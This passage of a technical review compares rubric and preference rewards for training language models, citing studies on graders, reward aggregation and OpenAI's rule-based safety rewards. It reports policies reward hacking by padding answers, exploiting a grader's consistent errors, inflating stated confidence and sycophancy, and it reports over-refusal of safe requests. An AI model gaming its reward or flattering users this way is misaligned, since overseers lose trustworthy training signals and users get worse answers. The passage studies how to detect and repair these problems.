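| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This is probably because the rubrics mostly reward answers for including specific content. Criteria that check for the presence of content, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carry 90.2% of the weight, while criteria against errors and unwanted content carry only 8.6%. During training, the weighted share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. But the proportion of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the rubric score, so the policy seems to have made more errors mainly because its answers were longer.

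Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, since they didn't train on rubrics with a different balance. They also had only one run per setting, and their panel of language models may make some of the same errors as the graders. Measured against medical experts' verdicts, the weak grader's F1 score (averaged over passes and failures) was 76.3, the strong grader's was 80.2, and the panel models' were between 79.7 and 80.9. The gap between the two graders is smaller by this measure than their agreement with the panel suggests.

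The judges without a rubric weren't neutral either. Their prompt told them to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer this training produced, so the 78.4% depends partly on the prompt.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds a similar reversal and attributes it to the weighted sum. Training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of medical criteria raised its *coverage*, the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, from 26.6 to 32.1. But its *appropriateness*, the score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer makes the right decision for this user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which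 requires that the answer not bury the referral to a doctor in text.

This is the problem from the warfarin example, where easy points made up for a wrong decision. Both explanations can be true. Combining the same criteria differently recovered up to 11 of the 28 lost points, so faults that the criteria don't mention could explain many of the rest. The reversal also doesn't happen on every task, since the same kind of training raised appropriateness by 16 points on writing tasks.

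### Correcting one bias can create another

A length penalty is the obvious way to discourage overlong answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Reward Bias Substitution*, training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a preference reward model. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens and did four training runs at each λ value of 0, 4 and 8.

As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, but accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty caused none of these losses.

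Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the length penalty led the model to exploit confidence instead of length. Shorter answers have less room for hedging, and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound sure. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because confidence rose only slightly and having less room to reason could also have lowered accuracy. Either way, a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have judged the penalty a success.

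They also prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish a real correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the true quality of every response is known. This is because the trained policy depends on the starting model as well as the reward. The same corrected reward, with the same scores, can work well with one starting model and badly with another.

In one test, a published correction for length bias reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses. However, only the correlations among responses to the same prompt affect GRPO training. Within that group, four of the five reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

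Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published bias corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward, either in a short training run or by selecting the best of many samples, with at least two starting models. The developer should then measure length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness, regardless of which one the correction targeted. This can rule out a shift in bias from one measured quality to another, but not to a quality that wasn't measured.

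### How a new signal weakened an old one in GPT-4o

OpenAI attributes the sycophancy of its April 2025 GPT-4o update to several changes that together weakened the primary reward signal. The changes included new thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, better use of memory, and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

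OpenAI's account doesn't include the weights, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the user-feedback signal scores them 0.4 and 0.8. The developer adds u times the feedback score to the unchanged primary score.

| u | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
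| 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The honest answer scores higher until u passes 0.5. In a GRPO group of just these two answers, the higher-scoring answer always gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, so training would push at full strength toward honesty when u is 0.4 and toward flattery when it is 0.6.

Changes that are harmless separately can also make the honest answer lose when combined. Suppose another change reduces the honest answer's lead on the primary signal from 0.20 to 0.15. The honest answer still wins if the developer makes only this change or only adds feedback at u = 0.4. If the developer does both, the honest answer loses by 0.01.

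OpenAI did not catch the problem before launch. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but no launch evaluation measured sycophancy, and the company released the model because the test users had responded well. Those user tests relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of evidence OpenAI had just added to the reward, so they were unlikely to expose the reward's bias.

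The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

Developers can guard against dilution with little effort by keeping a few hundred pairs of answers whose correct order is known, such as an honest and a flattering reply to the same message. After any change to the reward, they rescore the pairs with the complete reward and look for reversals. Lamparth and colleagues' argument implies that passing this test can't show that training will go well, but that a reversal is reason enough to stop.

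### Detecting exploitation during training

A second grader from another model family can help detect when a policy is exploiting its training grader. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the policy's answers to new prompts. On the medical test, the training grader's score climbed to 72%, while the second grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On the science test, the second grader's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

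It is a warning sign when one grader's scores rise while a second grader's fall. If the second grader were simply stricter, its scores would be lower throughout, but they wouldn't fall as the first grader's rose. The second grader's errors could also change as the policy's style changes, so a person should read some of the answers on which the two disagree. If both graders use the same rubric, the second also can't detect a quality that the rubric leaves out.

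**The policy's own probabilities.** Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no other grader. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sample ten answers per prompt, and measure how likely the policy is to write those answers with and without the rubric in view:

gap = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average log-probability per token with it)

If the two averages are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak graders, both the gap and the panel's reward stopped improving mid-training, while the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it.

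In medical runs at three model sizes, stopping where the gap was closest to zero gave a panel reward at most 0.13% below the best. Stopping at the highest training reward gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below the best. The check is therefore accurate, but in these runs it improved the panel reward only slightly. It also uses answers written to satisfy the rubric as the ideal, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

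To find qualities the rubric misses, a developer needs comparisons that don't use the rubric, or criteria kept out of training. One judge isn't enough. In the science experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge model preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and another preferred it in 90%. When judges differ this much, an expert has to read the answers.

**Editing answers before training.** The same study also shows how to check what a reward encourages before training a model. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them. Mentioning a rubric item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about 1 point, so the penalty for omitting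 the key advice was no larger than ordinary noise. A developer who sees such results should change the reward before training.

Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares responses from different stages of training, guesses what the policy might be exploiting and tests the guess with code. It found the start of hacking in all six of their runs, and its best version's estimate of when hacking started was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

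General chat benchmarks can fail to detect reward exploitation. When Wang and colleagues added a bonus for self-praise to the reward in an instruction-following task, the policy scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 after training without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising policy scored higher (10.5 compared with 8.5).

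### Repairs that change how criteria count

Yang and colleagues make shortcuts less reliable by removing a random part of each rubric at every training step, commonly 30% or 50% of the criteria. They grade all 16 responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria because GRPO compares those responses' scores with one another. The table shows the second grader's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

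| Training | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. Keeping the full-rubric checkpoint from the peak would have preserved more quality than dropout did late in training. It is therefore still necessary to check with a second grader and stop in time, but dropout adds almost no overhead and makes a late stop less harmful. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Nearly all these results come from single runs.

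Dropout works less well when a rubric's criteria overlap. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raised the second grader's score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout.

Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite, giving more weight to the criteria on which responses to the same prompt differed most. This scored 27.0%, below the unchanged rubric's 28.2%. The result is a reason for caution about SAW and other methods that shift weight toward objectives with more spread, because the spread may come from a shortcut the policy is starting to learn.

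*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changes the aggregation rule instead. Its method, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A response earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels this credit if the response makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

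Rewarding a policy only when it meets every criterion changes which improvements pay off most. For example, a policy might meet three equally weighted criteria 90%, 90% and 10% of the time, independently. Under a weighted sum, raising any of these rates by ten points adds 0.033 to the average reward, so the policy may as well improve whichever is easiest. If all three must be met together, the same increase adds only 0.009 for a 90% criterion but 0.081 for the 10% criterion.

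The table gives the medical results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three runs for each trained version.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

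Shorter answers hardly helped, so length wasn't the main cause. Asking the grader for one overall grade worked as well as ProRubric, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that their implicit version did better. ProRubric's advantage is that it gives the developer a few separate scores to inspect. Putting all the criteria into one all-or-nothing group would go too far, because in that version about two thirds of the response groups had identical rewards, and the policy learned nothing from them.

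ProRubric still left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model, because the policy could earn reward from one group while failing another. Fine-tuning on example answers released with the dataset, with no reinforcement learning and so no rubric reward, gave an appropriateness score of 66.3 and about the same coverage as ProRubric. It was the most successful option for medical advice in this study, though it lowered accuracy by 5 points on a graduate-level science test.

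### Whether a cheap grader is good enough

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* seems to contradict the warnings about weak graders. It compares up to 12 graders for training Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial rubrics. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight grader, scored an average of one point below those trained with the best grader in each test. Gemma cost $0.45 per 1,000 responses, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6 grading one criterion at a time. Policies trained with the cheapest grader that met an accuracy threshold were 2.7 points behind on average.

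Part of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from assuming that cheap graders are inaccurate. GPT-OSS-20B is among the cheapest graders in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, but in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison it agreed with the panel about 90% of the time, much more often than GPT-4o-mini did. Inaccurate graders did harm in both studies. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained with the weakest grader, LFM2 24B, scored much lower after training than before.

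The type of error matters too. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* cites earlier work on coding in which random errors in up to 20% of rewards lowered performance by only about one point. Random errors weaken the signal without changing which responses it favors. If a grader reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, a response that meets a criterion gets credit 80% of the time, and one that fails it gets credit 20% of the time. Over many responses, the errors tend to average out.

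A policy can learn to exploit a grader's consistent errors. Suppose a grader wrongly credits any answer that opens with a tidy summary, and only 2% of the untrained model's answers do. A test on the untrained model's answers would find this error in at most 2% of them. Training can then teach the policy to open every answer that way, after which the criterion no longer measures anything. Measured agreement with reference graders can't show whether training will exploit a grader's errors. On the harder medical prompts, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 score of about 0.76 against the reference graders. Training with Gemma as the grader produced one of the best policies. Qwen graded a policy that started as a copy of itself, and that policy scored lower after training than before.

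Training length also explains some of the difference. The runs in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* lasted about 100 steps and included no dedicated test for reward hacking. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the policies trained with the weak and strong graders were about one point apart on HealthBench at step 100 and almost four points apart at step 450. Steps aren't strictly comparable between studies with different settings, but a short run could easily end before the damage appears.

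The two sets of findings therefore don't conflict. A cheap, reasonably accurate grader can support a short run, but neither its price nor its initial agreement shows whether a model will exploit it in a longer one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* also judges its policies with the same kind of rubric used to train them, so its results don't measure qualities that the rubrics omit.

At the paper's prices, grading a run of 96,000 responses would cost about $43 with Gemma 4 26B and about $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6. If Gemma graded the training run, using Opus to check 300 responses at each of five checkpoints would add about $200. For most developers, that is a better use of money than using an expensive grader for every response, provided they also compare some of the checked responses without the rubric.

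## Testing the design against preference-only training

To find out whether training on preferences alone would have worked better, a developer has to train a second policy on a preference reward model and keep everything except the reward as similar as possible. The checks for reward hacking can detect a policy that has gone wrong, but they don't provide this comparison.

### What to hold fixed

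Both policies should start from the same model and train on the same prompts, with the same number of sampled responses per prompt. If each policy gets its own fine-tuning examples before reinforcement learning, the result reflects those examples as well as the reward.

Compute is harder to match because a reward model usually processes each response once, while a rubric grader may process it once per criterion and is often a much larger model. If the rubric run does better, the grader's size may be the reason. A third run can test this by having the same large model give each response one overall score without the criteria.

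The developer also needs to measure how far each run drifts from the starting model. In the training objective from the first section, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty strength β, so two runs with the same β can end up at very different distances from the starting model. GRPO's normalisation removes this scale effect, but one reward can still push the policy in a more consistent direction than another reward does. The policy that has moved further may show larger gains and more damage. The developer should therefore save checkpoints throughout both runs and compare those with similar drift.

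Researchers tend to spend more time on the method they are proposing, so both methods should get the same number of trial runs, the same freedom to repair faulty data and the same held-out test for picking a checkpoint. A count of human labour should include the hours spent writing rules, tuning grader prompts and auditing labels, as well as the number of labelled responses.

The test also has to be large enough. With 400 comparisons, excluding ties, a win rate of 55% is two standard errors above an even split. That standard error accounts only for variation from the choice of prompts, so the developer also needs repeated training runs.

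### Who should judge

A policy has an advantage when it is evaluated with the same rubric or reward model it was trained on. Changing the grader but keeping the rubric isn't enough to remove this advantage, since the judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study reversed their verdict when they stopped using the rubric.

Good judges know the subject, had no part in building either reward, and compare the answers without knowing which policy produced them. But their overall choices are still preferences, and a flattering answer can sway the judges. The test should therefore also measure something that neither reward used, such as the number of false claims in each answer.

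Liu and Wang found that a reward that predicts people's choices more accurately does not necessarily train a better policy. Measuring that accuracy therefore can't replace testing the design against preference-only training.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI made an early comparison that is still one of the most informative. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), they trained chat models to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. Their largest model was about the size of GPT-4, so the exact figures come from an older generation of systems.

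The researchers began with a written policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. For each kind of request, the policy specifies whether the model should comply, refuse briefly, or refuse more gently and acknowledge the user's emotional state. It also covers borderline requests that the model should answer, such as classifying a hateful text.

They then split the desired behaviour into 21 yes/no *propositions* about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "contains judgmental language" and "contains disallowed content". Rules group combinations of these into five classes, from ideal to disallowed. An ideal brief refusal apologises and declines without criticising the user or adding anything else.

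A language model grades each proposition, and the reward uses its probability of answering "yes" instead of a firm verdict. If the grader thinks a response is 80% likely to be judgmental, that feature is 0.8. For each class, Mu and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then rescale the results so that the five classes add up to 1. Depending on the type of request, this gives between 18 and 23 features. The complete reward is

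(score from a helpfulness reward model) + (sum of weight × feature)

The helpfulness model is trained on human comparisons on prompts that contain no unsafe requests, so the reward is a hybrid. The experiment compares rules with preference labels only on safety, since both sides learn helpfulness from preferences.

### Fitting the weights with a hinge loss

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to ranked examples. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four responses to order, such as a perfect refusal, two faulty refusals and one response with the disallowed content. The written policy determines the ranking, so nobody has to label these responses. For every pair in which response a should rank above response b, the loss is

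max(0, 1 + total(b) − total(a))

The loss reaches zero once a leads by at least 1.

Suppose the helpfulness model scores a polite refusal at 0.2 and a judgmental one at 0.5. The grader puts the probability of judgmental language at 0.05 for the polite refusal and 0.90 for the judgmental one. The table shows the effect of changing the weight on judgmental language when all other features are equal.

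| Weight on "judgmental" | Polite refusal | Judgmental refusal | Lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 1.30 |
| −1 | 0.15 | −0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| −1.6 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 1.06 | 0 |

At a weight of −1 the order is correct, but the lead is too small, so fitting continues. Because the loss uses the total reward, the penalty grows as large as needed to overcome the helpfulness model's bias. A developer who replaces the helpfulness model should therefore refit the weights.

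With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. However, the loss sets the same target lead for every pair, so the weights reflect the ranking but not how much worse a bomb recipe is than a rude refusal. A developer who wants a larger gap for serious violations could require a larger lead in those pairs.

### How accurate the grader had to be

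To tune the grader's prompts, researchers labelled every relevant proposition in 518 responses. The table shows the average accuracy on those responses.

| Grader | Training compute, compared with the largest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% |

The large grader's accuracy ranged from 82.9% for judging whether a response fully complies to 99.6% for identifying threatening language. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers tuned the prompts on the same responses.

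The extra-small grader was right about disallowed content only 7.4% of the time, so reversing its answers would make it useful, and weight fitting can do this by giving a feature the opposite sign. This may explain why the reward built on this grader ranked a worse response above the ideal one in only 5.2% of comparisons on requests that call for a brief refusal. The error rate was 23.2% on requests that call for a gentler refusal and 32.7% on requests the model should answer, compared with 0.5% and 1.5% for the large grader. In the trained policies, too, a larger grader mainly reduced needless refusals.

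### Rules against human safety ratings

For the preference baseline, annotators who had worked with similar instructions for months collected four responses to each safety prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. Mu and colleagues turned the ratings into comparisons and added them to the reward model's training data. They also fine-tuned each version's starting model on ideal responses, which annotators supplied for the baseline and a model wrote for the rule-based version.

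Researchers from the team then judged the responses, with the model names hidden and the order shuffled. By their own labels, 283 of the prompts called for an answer and 70 for a brief refusal.

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness preferences and human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
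| Helpfulness preferences and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules prevented most of the needless refusals, but the human ratings prevented every unsafe response in the test. Mu and colleagues combine the two results into an F1 score, which is 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for the human ratings. This score weights both errors equally, and a model with no safety training gets 95.8, more than the model trained with human safety ratings.

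The policy trained with rules had 12.3 percentage points fewer needless refusals than the policy trained on human ratings, but 2.7 points more unsafe responses. The policy trained on human ratings is therefore better if a point of unsafe responses is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a point of needless refusals. Many developers would set that ratio higher for requests about weapons.

Automated tests gave similar results. On unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2 rated 95.2% of the rule-trained model's responses as safe, compared with 98.8% of the baseline's. On XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, the rule-trained model answered 99.5% and the baseline 95.5%.

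That small gap on XSTest suggests that most of the baseline's refusals came from other prompts. XSTest supplied 198 of the safe prompts in the human evaluation. If the baseline refused about 9 of those, it must have refused about 34 of the other 85, which were real user messages that a moderation filter had flagged but the researchers considered acceptable. The baseline was therefore probably worse at handling borderline requests than harmless ones with alarming words.

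### The repaired baseline and the hybrid reward

The first model trained on the human ratings refused every safe request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to a shortage of bad refusals in the annotators' examples. Among the safe prompts, refusals were marked as good three times as often as they were marked as bad. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but this was enough to cause the problem. The researchers replaced one response to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, marked it as bad and trained again. The results above come from the model trained on the corrected data.

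This episode favors using rules, because the fault appeared only after a full training run, and fixing a rule is usually quicker than collecting new ratings. It also weakens the comparison, because the same imbalance may partly explain why the repaired baseline refused 15.3% of safe requests, and a further repair might have lowered that rate.

The rules needed 518 human-labelled responses, compared with more than 20,000 human-rated ones for preference-only training. When Mu and colleagues cut the ratings to 518, the smaller model refused 28.5% of safe requests, compared with 6.3% when trained with the rules. The rates of disallowed content were about equal. Different annotators labelled the two sets, and the label count excludes the time researchers spent writing propositions and adjusting prompts.

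Other runs with the smaller model show how much each part of the hybrid contributed. Two column headings in the paper's appendix appear to be swapped, so this report's table follows the descriptions in the paper's text.

| Reward on safety prompts | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model | 84.9% | 95.6% |
| Reward model with human safety ratings | 99.3% | 75.3% |
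| Helpfulness model and rules | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Rules only | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Reward model with human safety ratings, and rules | 96.2% | 91.7% |
| Helpfulness model and hand-set weights on the five classes | 98.6% | 87.7% |

Removing the helpfulness model from the safety prompts did little harm to the results, so most of the safety gain came from the rules. Even this run, though, still used the preference reward on ordinary prompts. The run in the last row used much larger weights than the fitted ones and produced fewer unsafe responses but more refusals. A developer who cares most about avoiding unsafe responses might choose it over the fitted version.

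The grader in this second table used the same propositions as the training reward, which favours the rules. The human evaluation is better evidence, although its judges were on the team that developed the method.

### Checklists against reward models

The title of Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues' *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) implies a more general result. The study covers ordinary instructions rather than safety, and its baselines include reward models trained on preferences.

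Four small models wrote responses of varying quality to each of 130,000 instructions from WildChat. For each instruction, a 72-billion-parameter model identified ways the responses might fail and turned these into a checklist of yes/no requirements, each weighted from 0 to 100. In early trials, the trained policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and suit its context.

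The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then generated two responses per instruction. The large model scored each response from 0 to 100 on every requirement, and the researchers averaged 25 scores per requirement to reduce noise. If code could check a requirement, they averaged the program's result with the model's score. Each response's total score was the weighted average of its scores on all the requirements.

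The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one requirement, labelled the response with the higher checklist score as preferred, and trained on these pairs with *direct preference optimization* (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, without a reward model or new responses during training. The totals therefore never served as a reward for reinforcement learning, and the policy never received the separate scores.

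The baselines used almost the same training recipe but had other scorers label the pairs. The scorers included Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter reward model, and ArmoRM, a smaller reward model that combines several learned scores. Another baseline used the same 72-billion-parameter judge and 25 samples, but without a checklist.

| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
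|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Large judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Large judge, checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval columns show scores adjusted for style and length. Checklists were the only source of labels that improved every score, but Skywork did better than checklists on these two tests.

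This split fits the rule about judges. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench measure whether a response meets stated requirements, which is what a checklist rewards. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a language model picks the better of two responses, which is closer to what Skywork was trained to predict. Each kind of reward did best on the tests that resemble it, and the paper's title overstates the results.

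The cleanest comparison is between the two rows for the large judge. Both use the same number of samples and the same policy, so the checklist probably explains the gains of 8.0 points on InFoBench and 5.0 on FollowBench. The comparison with Skywork is less clean because the size of the scorer and the amount of computation also differ. Grading with 25 samples took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, while training a policy took about three hours. Using five samples cut grading to 40 hours and kept most of the benefit, although results on FollowBench became less consistent.

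The method of writing the checklists also affected the scores. When the large model wrote them from the instruction alone, the trained model scored 76.9 on IFEval, slightly below the untrained model, and 72.8 on FollowBench. Looking at responses first, which Liu and Wang advise against, gave better results on both tests and about the same result on InFoBench.

Checklists also predicted recorded preferences less accurately than the reward models did. On the safety part of RewardBench, a test of reward models, checklists were 71.4% accurate, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that their method is not a substitute for safety training.

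Because the policy learned from a fixed set of its starting model's responses, it had little chance to search for answers that fool the grader. A longer run with fresh responses would give it that chance, so these results provide little evidence of how reliable checklists would be under GRPO.

### Criteria written for each comparison

In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with fresh responses and changed only the reward. Their policy was an in-house Alibaba model with 235 billion parameters.

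The system starts from a written guide to what good criteria look like. For each pair of responses, a language model first lists the differences that matter, then writes weighted criteria for that pair and scores the pair on each criterion from −2 to 2. If response A wins by 2 on accuracy (weight 3) and loses by 1 on tone (weight 1), its score is (3 × 2 − 1 × 1) / 4 = 1.25. To save computation, the system compares every response in a group with one randomly chosen member of the group. Separate checks, on length or format for example, add a fixed amount for each pass and subtract it for each failure.

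| Reward | IFEval | IFScale | EQ-Bench | JudgeMark-v2 | Chinese SimpleQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-score reward model | 82.3 | 54.8 | 82.2 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 68.4 |
| Same guide, each response scored alone | 82.7 | 56.2 | 81.6 | 49.4 | 77.2 | 69.4 |
| Criteria written for each pair | 83.0 | 59.0 | 81.2 | 54.4 | 79.1 | 71.3 |

The full system won on four of the five tests, and the reward model won on the fifth, EQ-Bench, which tests emotional understanding. The full system's average gain was 2.9 points, but it falls to 1.0 without JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing.

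The rubric side also relied on human preferences, because a search procedure had revised the guide to agree with people's labels on about 2,000 pairs. The result therefore supports storing what was learned from preferences as readable text rather than in a reward model's parameters, but it doesn't show that a developer can do without preferences. The system also needed a lot of compute, with 128 GPUs serving the judge and scoring taking 45% of each training step.

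### Rubrics learned from preferences

Rubric-ARM, the system from *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, relies even more on preferences. It alternates between training its judge and its rubric writer, both on preference labels. The judge first learns to predict the labels from the current rubrics, and the rubric writer then learns to produce rubrics that help the judge predict them.

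In the most relevant test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using rewards from one of two judges that had learned from preferences. The baseline judge, RM-R1, reasons before choosing, while Rubric-ARM writes out criteria first. Averaged over three benchmarks of instruction following and general chat, the model scored 46.8 before training, 52.3 with RM-R1 and 55.4 with Rubric-ARM. Rubric-ARM also led on all seven of the benchmarks' separate scores. This suggests that writing out criteria before choosing makes a preference judge more useful.

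A separate set of DPO results shows why copied baselines are risky. The researchers took several scores from earlier papers, including 82.0 on InFoBench for training with Skywork. Rubric-ARM scored 83.7. But when they evaluated the released checklist-trained model themselves, it scored 81.5 instead of the published 84.1. That 2.6-point difference is larger than Rubric-ARM's 1.7-point lead over Skywork, so the lead might disappear if one team evaluated both policies.

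### Comparing responses criterion by criterion

In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the starting model, prompts, grader and number of steps the same across a wide range of rewards. They trained Qwen3-8B with eight responses per prompt and three to five weighted criteria for each.

In their method, a judge compares every pair of responses on each criterion. A win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5, so a response that wins four comparisons, ties one and loses two has a win rate of 4.5/7, or 0.64. The method then raises the weight of criteria that separate the responses clearly and don't repeat other criteria, and mixes these weights with the original ones. Finally, it builds an imaginary best response from the highest win rate on each criterion and an imaginary worst response from the lowest. The reward for a real response is

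(distance to the worst) / (distance to the worst + distance to the best)

In one group of eight poems, the strongest poem was a distance of 0.232 from the worst profile and 0.013 from the best, which gives it a reward of 0.95. These values are relative to the group, so the best of eight bad poems can score as highly as the best of eight good ones.

| Reward | Average over four benchmarks | Judge tokens, in billions |
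|---|---|---|
| Full method, one criterion per request | 63.0 | 2.00 |
| Full method, all criteria in one request | 62.2 | 0.52 |
| One overall comparison per pair | 61.8 | 0.58 |
| Weighted average of the win rates | 59.8 | (not reported) |
| Best method that scores responses singly | 56.1 | 0.07 |

Splitting the comparison into criteria helped only when the win rates were combined with the distance formula. A plain weighted average of them did worse than asking which response was better overall. This is further evidence that a poor aggregation rule can cancel the benefit of good criteria.

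The 6.9-point gap between the full method and single scoring is less impressive than it looks, because about 90% of it comes from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a judge compares pairs, as it did in training. The same language model also supplied the training reward and judged the benchmarks, so the policies had already been trained to score well with that judge. Every judge in the table saw the rubric, and none was a trained preference reward model, so the study compares ways of using a rubric and does not test preference-only training.

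### Comparisons with human judges

Two other 2026 studies asked people to judge trained policies without using a rubric. In *RAR^2* (2026), experts compared answers from two policies, one trained with the rubric rewards of Gunjal and colleagues and the other with a version designed to be more reliable. On 100 health questions, they preferred the newer version 72 times and the older one 9 times, with 19 ties. On 100 questions from PRBench, a test of professional reasoning, they preferred the newer version 79 times and the older one 18 times, with 3 ties. These differences are large, but both policies learned from rubrics.

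The same study shows why a single grade from a language model isn't enough. Several models each graded the same 100 answers four times. Even GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent model the study describes, changed its total score for 24% of the answers between runs.

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), people without special expertise compared a trained policy with its starting model. By majority vote, the trained policy won 50.7% of comparisons and lost 8.7%. A panel of language models judged that it won 63.3% and lost 13.3%, with far fewer ties. This shows that training improved the answers, but a preference reward might have improved them as much.

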